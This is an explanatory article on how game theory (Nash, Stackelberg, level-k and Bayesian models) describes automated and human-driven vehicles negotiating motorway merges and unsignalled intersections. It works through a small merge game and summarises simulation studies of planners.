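# Stackelberg, Level-k and Bayesian Game Models of How Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles Merge and Cross Intersections

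## What makes merging and crossing a game between drivers?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Engineers use it to work out how an automated vehicle (AV), a car whose driving decisions come from software, should behave among human-driven vehicles (HDVs). Most driving doesn't need game theory, since fairly simple rule-based software already handles the majority of routine traffic (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, *Driving is a Game*, 2025). The difficulty arises where two paths meet and the drivers must settle among themselves who goes first. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 review by Crosato, Tian and colleagues, calls this a "space-sharing conflict", in which two road users evidently intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time.

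Such conflicts are common at motorway on-ramps. The ramp lane runs beside the main carriageway for a short distance, and a car on it has to join before the lane ends. Cars already on the motorway have priority. If there is a long gap, the joining driver can take it without negotiating. In dense traffic there may be no gap, and *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes how the joining car then gets in only if a driver on the main lane agrees to slow down. That driver could also change lane, but drivers more often adjust their speed. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore models only two consecutive cars in the queue, each choosing only its speed.

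At a roundabout, the entering driver must give way to cars already circulating, and no lane end forces them to enter, so they can wait at the line for a very long time. A circulating driver may leave at the next exit or carry on across the entry, so the entering driver has to guess their route as well as their speed. New cars keep arriving, and Lin and Tian (2025) stress in their survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, that an AV at a roundabout has to keep revising its beliefs about everyone around it. At a four-way junction without signals, the paths cross outright and timing errors have worse consequences.

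### Why predicting first and planning second gets stuck

Driving software usually perceives the scene, predicts where other road users will go, plans a path that avoids them, and then steers, in that order. The prediction does not change with the plan. According to *INTERACT* (2026), such cars drive too cautiously because the planner ignores the car's influence on the traffic. For example, a mainline driver would slow down if the car started to merge from the ramp, but the software predicts that the driver will hold speed because the car has not started to merge yet.

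Robotics researchers first met this problem with robots moving among pedestrians. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that models the people around it as independent of itself stops once the crowd gets dense. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, recount a later six-month cafeteria study in which the independence assumption made the robot stop frequently and cut its safety by a factor of three. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot with a perfect forecast of every individual freezes if its software doesn't model how people and robots make room for each other. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gives a similar example with cars, in which a leading planner gains nothing from knowing exactly how others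 will behave.

Google's test car had a related problem at a four-way stop in 2009. People tend to creep forward at these intersections to see what the others will do. The car kept waiting for them to stop completely and sat at its own line for far too long, according to Autoblog (2015), which cited a *New York Times* article. The cause was a rule about full stops more than a forecast, but the car similarly failed to account for other drivers waiting to see whether it would move.

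*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that all used the same prediction model in nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving data. The planner that predicted first and planned second completed 37.5% of its merges into an occupied neighbouring lane. A planner that made a new forecast for each manoeuvre it was considering, and allowed for several possible reactions to each, completed 75%. On an on-ramp, the predict-first planner took 11.5 seconds against 8.3 for the other, and despite its caution it still collided in 10% of runs. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the samples are small (the paper reports 20 runs per planner, although 37.5% of 20 is not a whole number) and a preset level of cooperativeness governed how the simulated HDVs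 behaved.

If the AV plans first and then forecasts everyone's reaction to its plan, the dependence still runs only one way, as *INTERACT* points out. In the on-ramp test of Mustafa and colleagues, three simpler planners that forecast reactions to the AV's own plan collided in 15 to 25% of runs because they overestimated the other driver's willingness to yield. What the AV should do depends on what the human will do, and what the human will do depends on the AV, so a model has to solve for both at once.

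### The merge game

In a small example, a merging car and a mainline car are on course to reach the merge point together. The **players** are their drivers, M in the merging car and H in the mainline car, and each may be a person or software. Each has two **actions**. M can Go or Wait, and H can Keep speed or Yield. Each chooses without having seen the other's choice. A **payoff**, or reward, is a number that scores an outcome for one driver by combining safety, progress and comfort. The table lists M's payoff and then H's.

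| | H yields | H keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |
| **M waits** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

If M goes and H yields, M gets in ahead and H loses a little time. If M waits and H keeps speed, H is unaffected and M merges behind. If M goes and H keeps speed, they collide or come close to it. If H slows to open a gap and M doesn't take it, both lose time. The payoffs are invented, and the argument depends mostly on their order and on a crash being far worse than any delay.

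A **best response** is the action with the highest payoff given what the other driver does. M's best response is Go if H yields (4 against 1) and Wait if H keeps speed (2 against −10). H's best response is Yield if M goes and Keep if M waits. Neither driver has an action that is best whatever the other does, so this is a game rather than two separate decisions.

This game easily reproduces the frozen car. Suppose M's software has learnt from recordings that 30% of mainline drivers slow down near a ramp. Going is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−10) = −5.8 on average, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7, so M waits. H sees M waiting and keeps speed, as the software forecast. The same happens with each following car, so the data never contradict the forecast. But the forecast was right only because M waited. If M had visibly started to move early enough, H's best response would have been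 to yield.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of actions from which no driver gains by changing only their own. In symbols, with $u_i$ for driver $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ for that driver's action and $s_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every alternative } s_i \text{ and every driver } i.$$

The merge game has two pure equilibria, Go/Yield and Wait/Keep. In each remaining cell, at least one driver would rather have chosen the other action.

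The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random between going and yielding. Let H yield with probability $q$. M's expected payoff is $4q - 10(1-q) = 14q - 10$ from going and $q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q$ from yielding. These are equal at $q = 0.8$, and the same calculation for H shows that M must also yield with probability 0.8. Both cars then go in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters, both yield in 64%, and one goes while the other yields in only 32%. Each driver's expected payoff is 1.2, which is less than either would get from the pure equilibrium they like least.

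The probabilities are more naturally read as describing a population of drivers that M meets, some of whom push and some of whom don't, than as each driver choosing at random. The 4% is not a forecast of crashes, because it depends on the invented crash payoff of −10. With a crash payoff of −100, each car in this equilibrium would give way about 97% of the time. Both would press on in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, but both would hesitate in 94%.

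### Nash equilibrium does not pick the outcome

Two stable outcomes remain, and the definition does not determine which will happen. M prefers Go/Yield and H prefers Wait/Keep. If each driver acts on their own preference, M goes and H keeps speed, which is the one outcome both wanted to avoid. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) similarly proves that, for two cars at a junction, an equilibrium always exists, but there are often several, the cars prefer different ones, and the actions they take may not match any of them.

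Software that solves such games therefore needs an extra rule to choose an equilibrium, and the obvious rules don't do this reliably. The planner in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) takes the equilibrium with the lowest combined cost to both sides, but in the merge game both pure equilibria add up to 6, so the rule returns a tie. Distelzweig and colleagues use iterated best response, in which the program repeatedly improves each car's plan against the others' current plans until it approaches an equilibrium. In a bare version of this method applied to the merge game, the result depends on the opening guess. If M begins by supposing that H will keep speed, the process settles at once on Wait/Keep; if M supposes that H will yield, it settles on Go/Yield. If the two update simultaneously from Go/Keep, they both back off, then both press on,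 and repeat this cycle forever.

*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) warns that some solvers make the choice inside their numerical method, so users may not notice that there was a choice. Even a sensible rule in the AV helps only if the human in the other car happens to follow a compatible one.

Researchers use three families of model to describe how drivers choose their actions when merging and crossing. In leader–follower (Stackelberg) games, one driver commits first; in level-k models, each driver reasons only a limited number of steps about the other; and in Bayesian games, each driver assigns probabilities to the other drivers' hidden types.

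### From a table to a moving car

Real drivers have more than two actions to choose from. To treat a moving car as a player in a game, a modeller needs a list of actions, a payoff for each instant, and a way to look ahead. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) is a good example because it gives every number used in its junction model.

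The model describes each car by its position, speed and heading. Every 0.25 seconds, the driver picks one of six actions: hold speed, accelerate at 2.5 m/s², brake at 2.5 m/s², brake hard at 5 m/s², or turn left or right at 45 degrees per second. The reward for each step is a weighted sum of six terms.

| Term | How the model scores it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 if a 5 × 2 m box around the car overlaps another car's box | 1000 |
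| Road edge | −1 if the box crosses the road boundary | 500 |
| Separation | −1 if a larger box, 8 × 2.4 m, overlaps another car's larger box | 100 |
| Lane | −1 if the car strays into oncoming traffic or the wrong exit lane | 50 |
| Progress | minus the distance in metres still to go to the target lane | 5 |
| Speed | the speed in m/s | 1 |

Other planners use much the same factors. Distelzweig and colleagues, for instance, add a penalty for collisions and near misses to scores for progress and comfort.

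The modeled driver looks four steps ahead, which is one second, and weights each step at 0.8 times the one before. With six actions and four steps, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all. The model caps speed at 5 m/s, and a car that drives straight at its target at that speed for the whole second scores about 56 points more than a car that stands still. A collision in the last step loses 512 points, far more than the driver could gain from speed. Intruding on another car's separation box loses 100 points in the first step but only 51 in the last. If speed is the only gain, the driver will therefore plan to intrude slightly in the last step, but never sooner.

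The driver finds the best sequence but carries out only its first action. A quarter of a second later, every car has moved, and the driver solves the problem again from the new positions. This is called **receding-horizon** planning. It makes a merge a long series of small games whose payoffs change as the cars move. Each cell of the merge table now stands for the total reward from a pair of acceleration sequences, and once H has dropped back by about a car length, Go/Keep may no longer cause a collision.

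Replanning also makes small movements useful. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) considers a left turn across the path of an oncoming car whose driver may or may not yield. A car that must commit to a single safe plan has to stay outside the junction. A better plan is to enter far enough to show that it intends to turn, while still able to stop, and then respond to what the other driver does. The human drivers who confused Google's car in 2009 were doing roughly this. How much of this behaviour a planner can discover on its own depends on how far ahead it looks. Looking one second ahead may be enough for creeping into a junction, where a car travels 5 metres in that time. On a motorway a car travels about 30 metres in a second and has to plan its merge much further ahead.

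The reward depends on where the other cars will be, so the driver cannot rank the 1,296 sequences without some assumption about what the others will do. Tian and colleagues note that the problem is not well defined without that assumption. The game model supplies it.

A modeller could use a Nash equilibrium here, but that presumes drivers who calculate without limit and trust each other to do the same. **Bounded rationality** is the idea that real decision-makers do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 asked for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms have. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people play games in the laboratory, later applied the idea to strategic choices. In a well-known experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each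 player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but hardly anyone did at first. Many players seemed to reason only one or two steps about the others. Drivers have less time and worse information than Nagel's players, and Mustafa and colleagues count the assumption of rational, payoff-maximising humans among the main weaknesses of game-theoretic planners. In the merge game, a single step of reasoning can change the outcome. M will wait if M expects H to hold speed regardless, but go if M expects H to notice the ramp and play safe.

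## How does a leader–follower model settle who goes first?

The merge game has two stable outcomes because neither driver has to choose before the other. A leader–follower model, or **Stackelberg game**, puts the choices in order. One player (the leader) commits to an action, and the other (the follower) sees it and picks a best response. The leader can predict that response and chooses with it in mind.

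The solution starts with the follower's best response to each move the leader could make. Suppose M leads. If M goes, H's best response is to yield (a payoff of 2 against −10), and M gets 4. If M waits, H keeps speed (4 against 1), and M gets 2. M therefore goes, and the outcome is Go/Yield. Now suppose H leads. If H keeps speed, M waits and H gets 4. If H yields, M goes and H gets 2. H therefore keeps speed, and the outcome is Wait/Keep.

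In symbols, let $u_L$ and $u_F$ be the actions of the leader and the follower, and $R_L$ and $R_F$ their payoffs. Then

$$u_L^* = \arg\max_{u_L} R_L\big(u_L, \mathrm{BR}(u_L)\big), \qquad \mathrm{BR}(u_L) = \arg\max_{u_F} R_F(u_L, u_F),$$

and the leader's choice together with the follower's response to it is a **Stackelberg equilibrium**. If the follower has several equally good responses, the modeller must also decide which one the leader should expect. The merge game has no such ties.

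Both outcomes were already Nash equilibria, so the leader–follower model only selects one of them, and which one depends entirely on who leads. Each driver would rather lead, since the leader gets 4 and the follower 2. But the payoffs don't determine which driver leads, and "leader" doesn't mean the car in front.

### When both drivers lead, or both follow

Each driver solves the game privately, based on their own belief about who leads. If their beliefs differ, neither solution occurs. The table shows the drivers' actions and the resulting payoffs to M and H.

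| | H assumes H leads | H assumes M leads |
|---|---|---|
| **M assumes M leads** | Go/Keep: −10, −10 | Go/Yield: 4, 2 |
| **M assumes H leads** | Wait/Keep: 2, 4 | Wait/Yield: 1, 1 |

The drivers face the original game again, but with assumptions about roles in place of actions. If both assume they lead, they collide. If both assume they follow, both slow down, and they do the same again if nothing has changed when they replan. The result is a deadlock, in which every driver waits for another and nobody moves. Drivers can't agree on roles beforehand because they have no direct means of communication and no agreed policy (*Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, 2020).

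Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, call this problem "conflict" and measure its effect in a simulated lane change. Two cars started in adjacent lanes, side by side or staggered by up to 6.9 metres, and one of them had to move into the other's lane. Each car planned 4 seconds ahead, replanned every 0.4 seconds and kept its assumed role throughout. Runs lasted at most 10 seconds, and failed runs counted as 10 seconds.

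The cars finished in 4.87 seconds on average when both assumed that the lane-changer would drop in behind, and in 6.25 seconds when both assumed that it would go ahead. The average rose to 9.89 seconds when each assumed it was the leader, because they almost always failed to finish safely, and to 10.0 seconds when each assumed it was the follower, because no run succeeded. Even when the cars agreed on roles, some runs ended in a collision when the lane-changer tried to get ahead of a car that had started in front of it.

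Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, simulated two cars at a crossing, both starting from rest and both programmed as leaders, and one of them still gave way. Identical cars with identical roles should behave identically, so some small asymmetry in the simulation probably broke the tie. In other runs the roles were consistent, but the leader could still end up yielding if the predicted collision penalty was high enough. This makes sense because a follower moving too fast and too close to stop cannot yield, so the leader loses its advantage.

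### Planning through the other driver's response

A planner can avoid the question of roles by always treating the AV as the leader. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this with two optimisations, one inside the other. Let $x_0$ be the current positions and speeds of the cars, $u_R$ the AV's steering and acceleration over the next few steps, and $u_H$ the human driver's. The inner problem predicts the human's reply to any plan the AV might adopt:

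$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

The outer problem chooses the AV's plan, given that reply:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

Planning is receding-horizon, so the AV solves both problems again after each step.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues against solving the full game because it takes too much computation, has several equilibria and is a poor model of how people decide. Dragan and her colleagues therefore assume that the person takes the AV's behaviour as given and responds as well as they can, without trying to influence the AV.

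The AV has no access to the human's steering wheel or pedals, but $u_H^*$ depends on $u_R$, so changing its own plan also changes the human's. Engineers call a system underactuated if it has fewer controls than moving parts. A crane, for example, moves its hanging load only by moving the trolley above it. For small changes of plan, the effect on the AV's reward has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

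The term $\partial R_R / \partial u_R$ is what the AV would gain if the human did not react. A planner that predicts the human's motion before planning its own accounts only for this term. The product that follows it is the gain from the human's reaction. In the merge game, M goes because of this second gain, since going makes H switch from Keep to Yield.

Planning this way produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. The AV merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. Drivers in a simulator mostly reacted as planned.

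To predict the human's reply, the AV needs the human's reward function, a weighted sum much like the one in the junction model of Tian and colleagues. Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the reward that best explains how people drove in a simulator. For this step, Sadigh and colleagues assume that people are only roughly optimal, so better manoeuvres are more likely but not certain. For planning, they ignore this randomness and assume the human will choose the single best reply.

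Another problem, according to *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), is that the nested formula amounts to selfish planning if the AV's reward covers only its own progress and avoiding collisions. The modelled human accepts whatever the AV does, so the AV picks the plan with the highest reward for itself as long as the human can still avoid a crash. Suppose that yielding required H to brake hard and was worth −5 instead of 2. H would still yield, because −5 is better than −10, and M would still go. The formula works well if the designers write the human behaviour they want into the AV's reward, for example as a bonus for slowing the other car down.

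### What the follower can see

A leader–follower model assumes that the follower sees the leader's action before choosing, knows its own payoffs and picks the best reply. It also assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that the human replies to the AV's whole plan, including the part the AV hasn't carried out yet.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, object that drivers react with a delay. A driver can observe what another driver does in one time step and respond only in the next, so when the follower has to choose, the leader's current action is still unknown. In their model, the follower instead picks the action with the best worst case, which game theorists call a **maximin** strategy:

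$$u_F^* = \arg\max_{u_F}\; \min_{u_L} R_F(u_L, u_F).$$

In the merge game with M leading, H's worst-case payoff is 1 for Yield (if M waits) and −10 for Keep (if M goes), so H yields. M expects this and goes. With H leading, M's worst-case payoff is 1 for Wait and −10 for Go, so M waits and H keeps speed. Both outcomes match the Stackelberg ones, but the reasoning is different and gives different outcomes in some other situations.

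The maximin follower yields whatever the leader does. If M waits, H has slowed unnecessarily and must correct this at the next step, whereas a follower who could see M waiting would keep speed and get a payoff of 4. The maximin follower also ignores how likely the worst case is. Calculated as for the mixed equilibrium, an ordinary best response for H is to keep speed unless M goes with a probability above 0.2, but the maximin follower yields even when that probability is one in a thousand.

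The leader also loses some power in this version. Its actual choice does not appear in the maximin formula, so it cannot change the follower's reply within the same step. A car creeping over the line still influences the follower, but only at the next step, when the follower calculates again from the new positions.

Li and colleagues also point out that the delay could make the leader cautious instead, since a leader who knows the follower can't see the current move can't count on a reply to it. M then compares the worst cases and waits, even though it is the leader, and H responds by keeping speed. This is the same model with the leader and follower labels swapped, so the delay doesn't settle who goes first. Li and colleagues use the version in which the leader goes first because it matches the convention that the car arriving first has priority.

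Later models have the follower predict what the leader will do instead of assuming the worst case. *TSC* (2026) trains many simulated cars by trial and error, with each car treating some of its neighbours as leaders. A car cannot observe its leaders' actions when it decides, so it responds to predicted ones. The solution is therefore approximate, and it is biased if the predictions are biased.

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) considers followers who know the leader only from past encounters. The delay then matters less, but a leader that randomises may not get the response it wants, because the follower reacts to the frequencies they happen to have seen. Suppose a fleet of AVs goes in 30% of merges. H should yield, since 30% is above the 20% threshold. But a driver who has met three of these cars has a 34% chance of having seen all three wait, and may well keep speed. A fleet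 that always goes avoids this problem, because drivers only ever see its cars go.

### Who gets to lead

Traffic law can supply the roles. Li and colleagues make the car closer to the junction the leader, and break ties in favour of the car on the right and then the car going straight. Rules for pairs of cars may not settle the order of a larger group. If four cars reach a four-way junction together, each follows the car on its right and leads the car on its left, so no car goes first.

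Mainline priority alone can't explain who goes first at an on-ramp. If it did, the mainline vehicle (H) would always lead and the merging vehicle (M) would always wait, but merging drivers sometimes force their way in.

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) define the roles by intention. A leader intends to proceed, while a follower intends to yield and so plays maximin. Leaders don't always end up in front. As the ramp runs out, the merging car faces a large penalty for leaving the road, so it will accept a gap that is uncomfortable but not dangerous. A mainline leader can foresee this and slow down for their own safety.

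The AV can't observe the other driver's intention, so it has to infer it. Liu and colleagues' program starts with a probability that the other car is the leader and a probability that it is the follower. After each time step, it compares the car's movement with what a leader and a follower would each have done, and raises the probability of the role that fits better. It then plans using the average reward over the two roles.

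In the merge game, let $p$ be M's probability that H is a follower. As in the mixed equilibrium, M does better to go if $p$ is above 0.8. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 and M sees H ease off slightly, which a follower is four times as likely to do as a leader. That raises $p$ to exactly 0.8, and a second such observation raises it to 0.94, so M would go based on payoffs alone. But Liu and colleagues also cap the probability of an unsafe outcome. With a cap of 5%, M needs a third observation, which raises $p$ to 0.98. M uses up ramp while it makes these observations.

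Liu and colleagues assume that the other driver's role stays the same during the merge. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, allow it to change. In their model, the human also guesses the AV's role and tends to take the opposite one, so an AV that moves like a leader can turn the human into a follower. When planning, the AV predicts how its next few movements will look to the human, how likely the human is then to switch roles, and how the rest of the crossing would go in each case.

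In a simulated intersection, with 1,000 runs for each setting, a human who started as the leader always arrived first when neither car tried to persuade the other. When the AV planned to persuade and knew that the human would switch roles readily, it arrived first in 87.8% of runs against the same kind of human. Overestimating the human's readiness did little harm. If the human had only a 30% chance of switching at each opportunity and the AV assumed 100%, the AV still arrived first in 78.1% of runs. No run in any setting ended in a collision.

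Underestimating the chance that the human would switch roles made much more difference. Against a human who was certain to switch, an AV that assumed a 98% chance arrived first in 78.9% of runs, while one that assumed 95% never arrived first. This is because the safety limit allowed only a 2% chance of coming too close, so a 5% doubt that the human would switch ruled out the assertive plan. The simulated human followed the same model that the AV used to predict them, and real drivers may not switch roles so neatly.

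### Where driving style enters

A leader–follower model has no built-in term for how aggressive or timid a driver is. Driving style can be represented through a driver's role as leader or follower, as in Liu and colleagues' model, or through the weights in the driver's payoffs. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) gives each driver an aggressiveness index between 0 and 1 that adjusts their payoffs. The index also affects how hard the driver accelerates and how large an intruding car seems to them, but these effects on control and perception are outside the game.

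In the merge game, the weights make little difference to what a follower does. If M leads and goes, H yields as long as yielding is better than a crash, so an irritable H who values yielding at −9 behaves the same way as a patient one. The weights matter more when the cars are moving and can yield by a little or a lot, but which car leads still largely determines the outcome.

Weights can, however, make the role matter less. Geary and colleagues give driver $i$ an altruism weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and replace the payoff $r_i$ with

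$$r_i^* = (1-\alpha_i)\, r_i + \alpha_i\, r_{-i},$$

where $r_{-i}$ is the other driver's payoff. In the merge game, Go/Yield is then worth $4 - 2\alpha$ to M and Wait/Keep is worth $2 + 2\alpha$, so M prefers to let H go first if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. The same threshold applies to H. If M is selfish and H is altruistic, both want Go/Yield and it no longer matters who leads. If both are selfish, or both altruistic, the conflict remains. With weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, that happens for half of all pairs.

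Geary and colleagues reduce the share further with "augmented altruism", in which each driver also takes the other's altruism into account. For payoffs like those of the merge game, the share falls to $2\ln 2 - 1$, or about 39%. Their calculation requires the drivers to know each other's altruism weights. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) aims to infer the other driver's weight during the encounter, with the AV as leader. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the AV probe for the driver's style, for example by inching forward at an intersection. The AV learnt more this way than by watching passively.

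Geary and colleagues also tested whether people consider the other driver's style. Eleven participants changed lanes in a simulator next to an AV, after hearing that it was more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they were. The AV ran the same program every time. Participants who believed it was more aggressive than they were merged behind it, and those who believed it was less aggressive merged ahead. Their altruism presumably stayed the same between runs while their expectations of the AV changed, so a weight on their own payoffs cannot account for the difference.

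## How does level-k reasoning represent cautious and aggressive drivers?

In a **level-k model**, drivers differ in how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and doesn't forecast anyone's decisions. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. For two drivers, with $a_i^{(k)}$ for the action of driver $i$ at level $k$,

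$$a_i^{(k)} = \arg\max_{a_i}\, u_i\big(a_i, a_{-i}^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad k \ge 1,$$

and the **level-0 rule** supplies $a_i^{(0)}$. The calculation starts at the bottom and works up, so it avoids the circular reasoning behind a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has to agree on a leader. Drivers can have identical payoffs and still drive differently, because they expect different things of each other. That fits the participants in Geary and colleagues' simulator, who treated the same car differently depending on what they had heard about it.

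### How many steps people reason

Level-k reasoning comes from the guessing game, in which the player whose number is closest to a fraction $p$ of the average wins. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game in a classroom and varied $p$ between sessions. Her model starts from 50, the expected average if people choose at random. A player who reasons one step chooses $50p$, and a player who expects the others to do that chooses $50p^2$. If the target is half the average, the first three steps are 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If it is two-thirds, they are about 33, 22 and 15.

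In the sessions with these two fractions, almost half of the first choices were near the one-step or two-step number, with few in between. Only 6 to 10% were at three steps or beyond. The average in the one-half sessions was 27, so the winning target was about 13.5, close to the two-step number. A player who chose the equilibrium number, 0, would have done worse than one who stopped at two steps. Nagel's players chose lower numbers over four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps.

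Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used payoff tables like that of the merge game, but with three actions for each player. They tested for five types of player who reason imperfectly and one who forecasts the others correctly, and rejected the last. According to the survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, 17 of the people who clearly fitted one type were "worldly" players, who expect a mix of level-1 and equilibrium play. Nine were level 1, six were level 0, five played the equilibrium and one was level 2. But a similar experiment that Stahl and Wilson had published a year earlier found 18 level-2 players, eight level-1 players and nine equilibrium players. How many steps of reasoning people appear to take therefore depends on which types the analyst allows for. Crawford and colleagues suspect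 that the worldly type, which has more adjustable parameters, fits noise in the data.

The clearest evidence in their survey comes from a 2006 experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which 88 people each played 16 two-person guessing games. Forty-three players each matched one type's predictions exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium play. Two-person games are also closer to driving than Nagel's, where one player hardly affects the average. Crawford and colleagues conclude from the experiments they reviewed that most people reason one to three steps, and that level 0 exists mainly in level-1 players' assumptions about others. Unlike drivers, who watch each other move, players in the two-person experiments got no feedback between games.

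### Levels in the merge game

Engineers at the University of Michigan and Bilkent University applied level-k reasoning to traffic, first on motorways and then at junctions. Tian and colleagues preferred it to the leader–follower model that some of them had used before, because every car in that model ran the same strategy and they wanted simulated traffic in which drivers differ. They used only levels 1 and 2, because the laboratory experiments suggest that these are the most common.

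In this model, a level-0 driver treats every other car as stationary for the whole one-second planning period. The driver still avoids a car that is already in the way, since cars can stop from top speed in about 3 metres. But the driver ignores a car that is about to arrive, and in effect assumes that everyone else will give way.

In the merge game, a level-0 driver therefore presses on (Go for M, Keep for H). A level-1 driver expects this and gives way, because a payoff of 2 is better than −10. A level-2 driver expects the other to give way and presses on, because 4 is better than 1. A level-3 driver gives way again, and the levels alternate from there.

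| | H is level 0 | H is level 1 | H is level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M is level 0** | Go/Keep: crash | Go/Yield | Go/Keep: crash |
| **M is level 1** | Wait/Keep | Wait/Yield: both wait | Wait/Keep |
| **M is level 2** | Go/Keep: crash | Go/Yield | Go/Keep: crash |

A level-1 driver who meets a level-2 driver mistakes them for level 0 but still predicts their action correctly, so the encounter ends well. Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers collide. The same failures occur when both drivers assume they are the follower or both assume they are the leader. Replanning does not necessarily prevent them, because a driver with a fixed level reaches the same expectation from the new positions, whatever the other car has just done.

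Cars can have more room in practice than the table assumes. A level-1 driver assumes the other car will never brake, but will still go if there is time to clear the junction before that car arrives. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, therefore, groups of level-1 cars deadlock only some of the time, and groups of level-2 cars collide only some of the time.

### The level-0 rule decides who is aggressive

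Whether a level-1 driver is cautious or aggressive depends on how the model defines the level-0 driver. If the level-0 driver always gives way, the level-1 driver presses on and the level-2 driver gives way, so every label in the table above reverses.

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) consider it unrealistic that a driver would choose purely at random, as the level-0 player does in most laboratory studies. They try two alternatives. A "maxmax" driver picks the action with the best possible outcome, and a "maxmin" driver picks the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad, like the cautious follower in Li and colleagues' junction model.

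| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat other cars as stationary | presses on | gives way | presses on |
| Maxmax | presses on | gives way | presses on |
| Maxmin | gives way | presses on | gives way |
| Choose at random | either, equally often | gives way | presses on |

Under the random rule, a level-1 driver's expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3 for pressing on and 1.5 for giving way.

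A level-0 rule can also remove the difference between the levels. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) studies a motorway merge and uses separate level-0 rules for the two roads. On the main road, the level-0 driver watches only the car ahead, braking if a collision with it is less than 7 seconds away and braking hard if it is less than 4. On the ramp, the driver becomes more likely to try to merge as the end approaches, but merges only if the gaps in front and behind are long enough. In the merge game, these rules amount to Wait for M and Keep for H. This is a Nash equilibrium, so each action is the best response to the other and every higher level repeats it. Mainline traffic therefore always goes first, and no level is more aggressive than another. The levels do differ in the paper's full simulation, but the level-1 drivers there crash far more often than the others, so they can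 hardly be called cautious.

### Is a reasoning level a temperament?

Tian and colleagues describe level 1 as cautious and level 2 as aggressive, and use a mix of the two to represent driving styles. This is convenient because one reward function and one number per driver produce both kinds of behaviour. However, adding reasoning steps soon stops producing new behaviour. In *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) found that level-0 and level-2 drivers behaved alike, so they kept only a conservative type and an aggressive type. The number of steps is therefore just a way to generate these two driving styles.

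A level-2 driver also isn't aggressive in the usual sense. They value speed and dislike crashes as much as a level-1 driver does, but they press on because they are certain the other driver will yield. They would still go if the crash payoff in the merge game were −1,000 instead of −10, because they assign a crash zero probability. A driver who presses on because they enjoy the risk or are in a hurry ought to respond to the size of the penalty.

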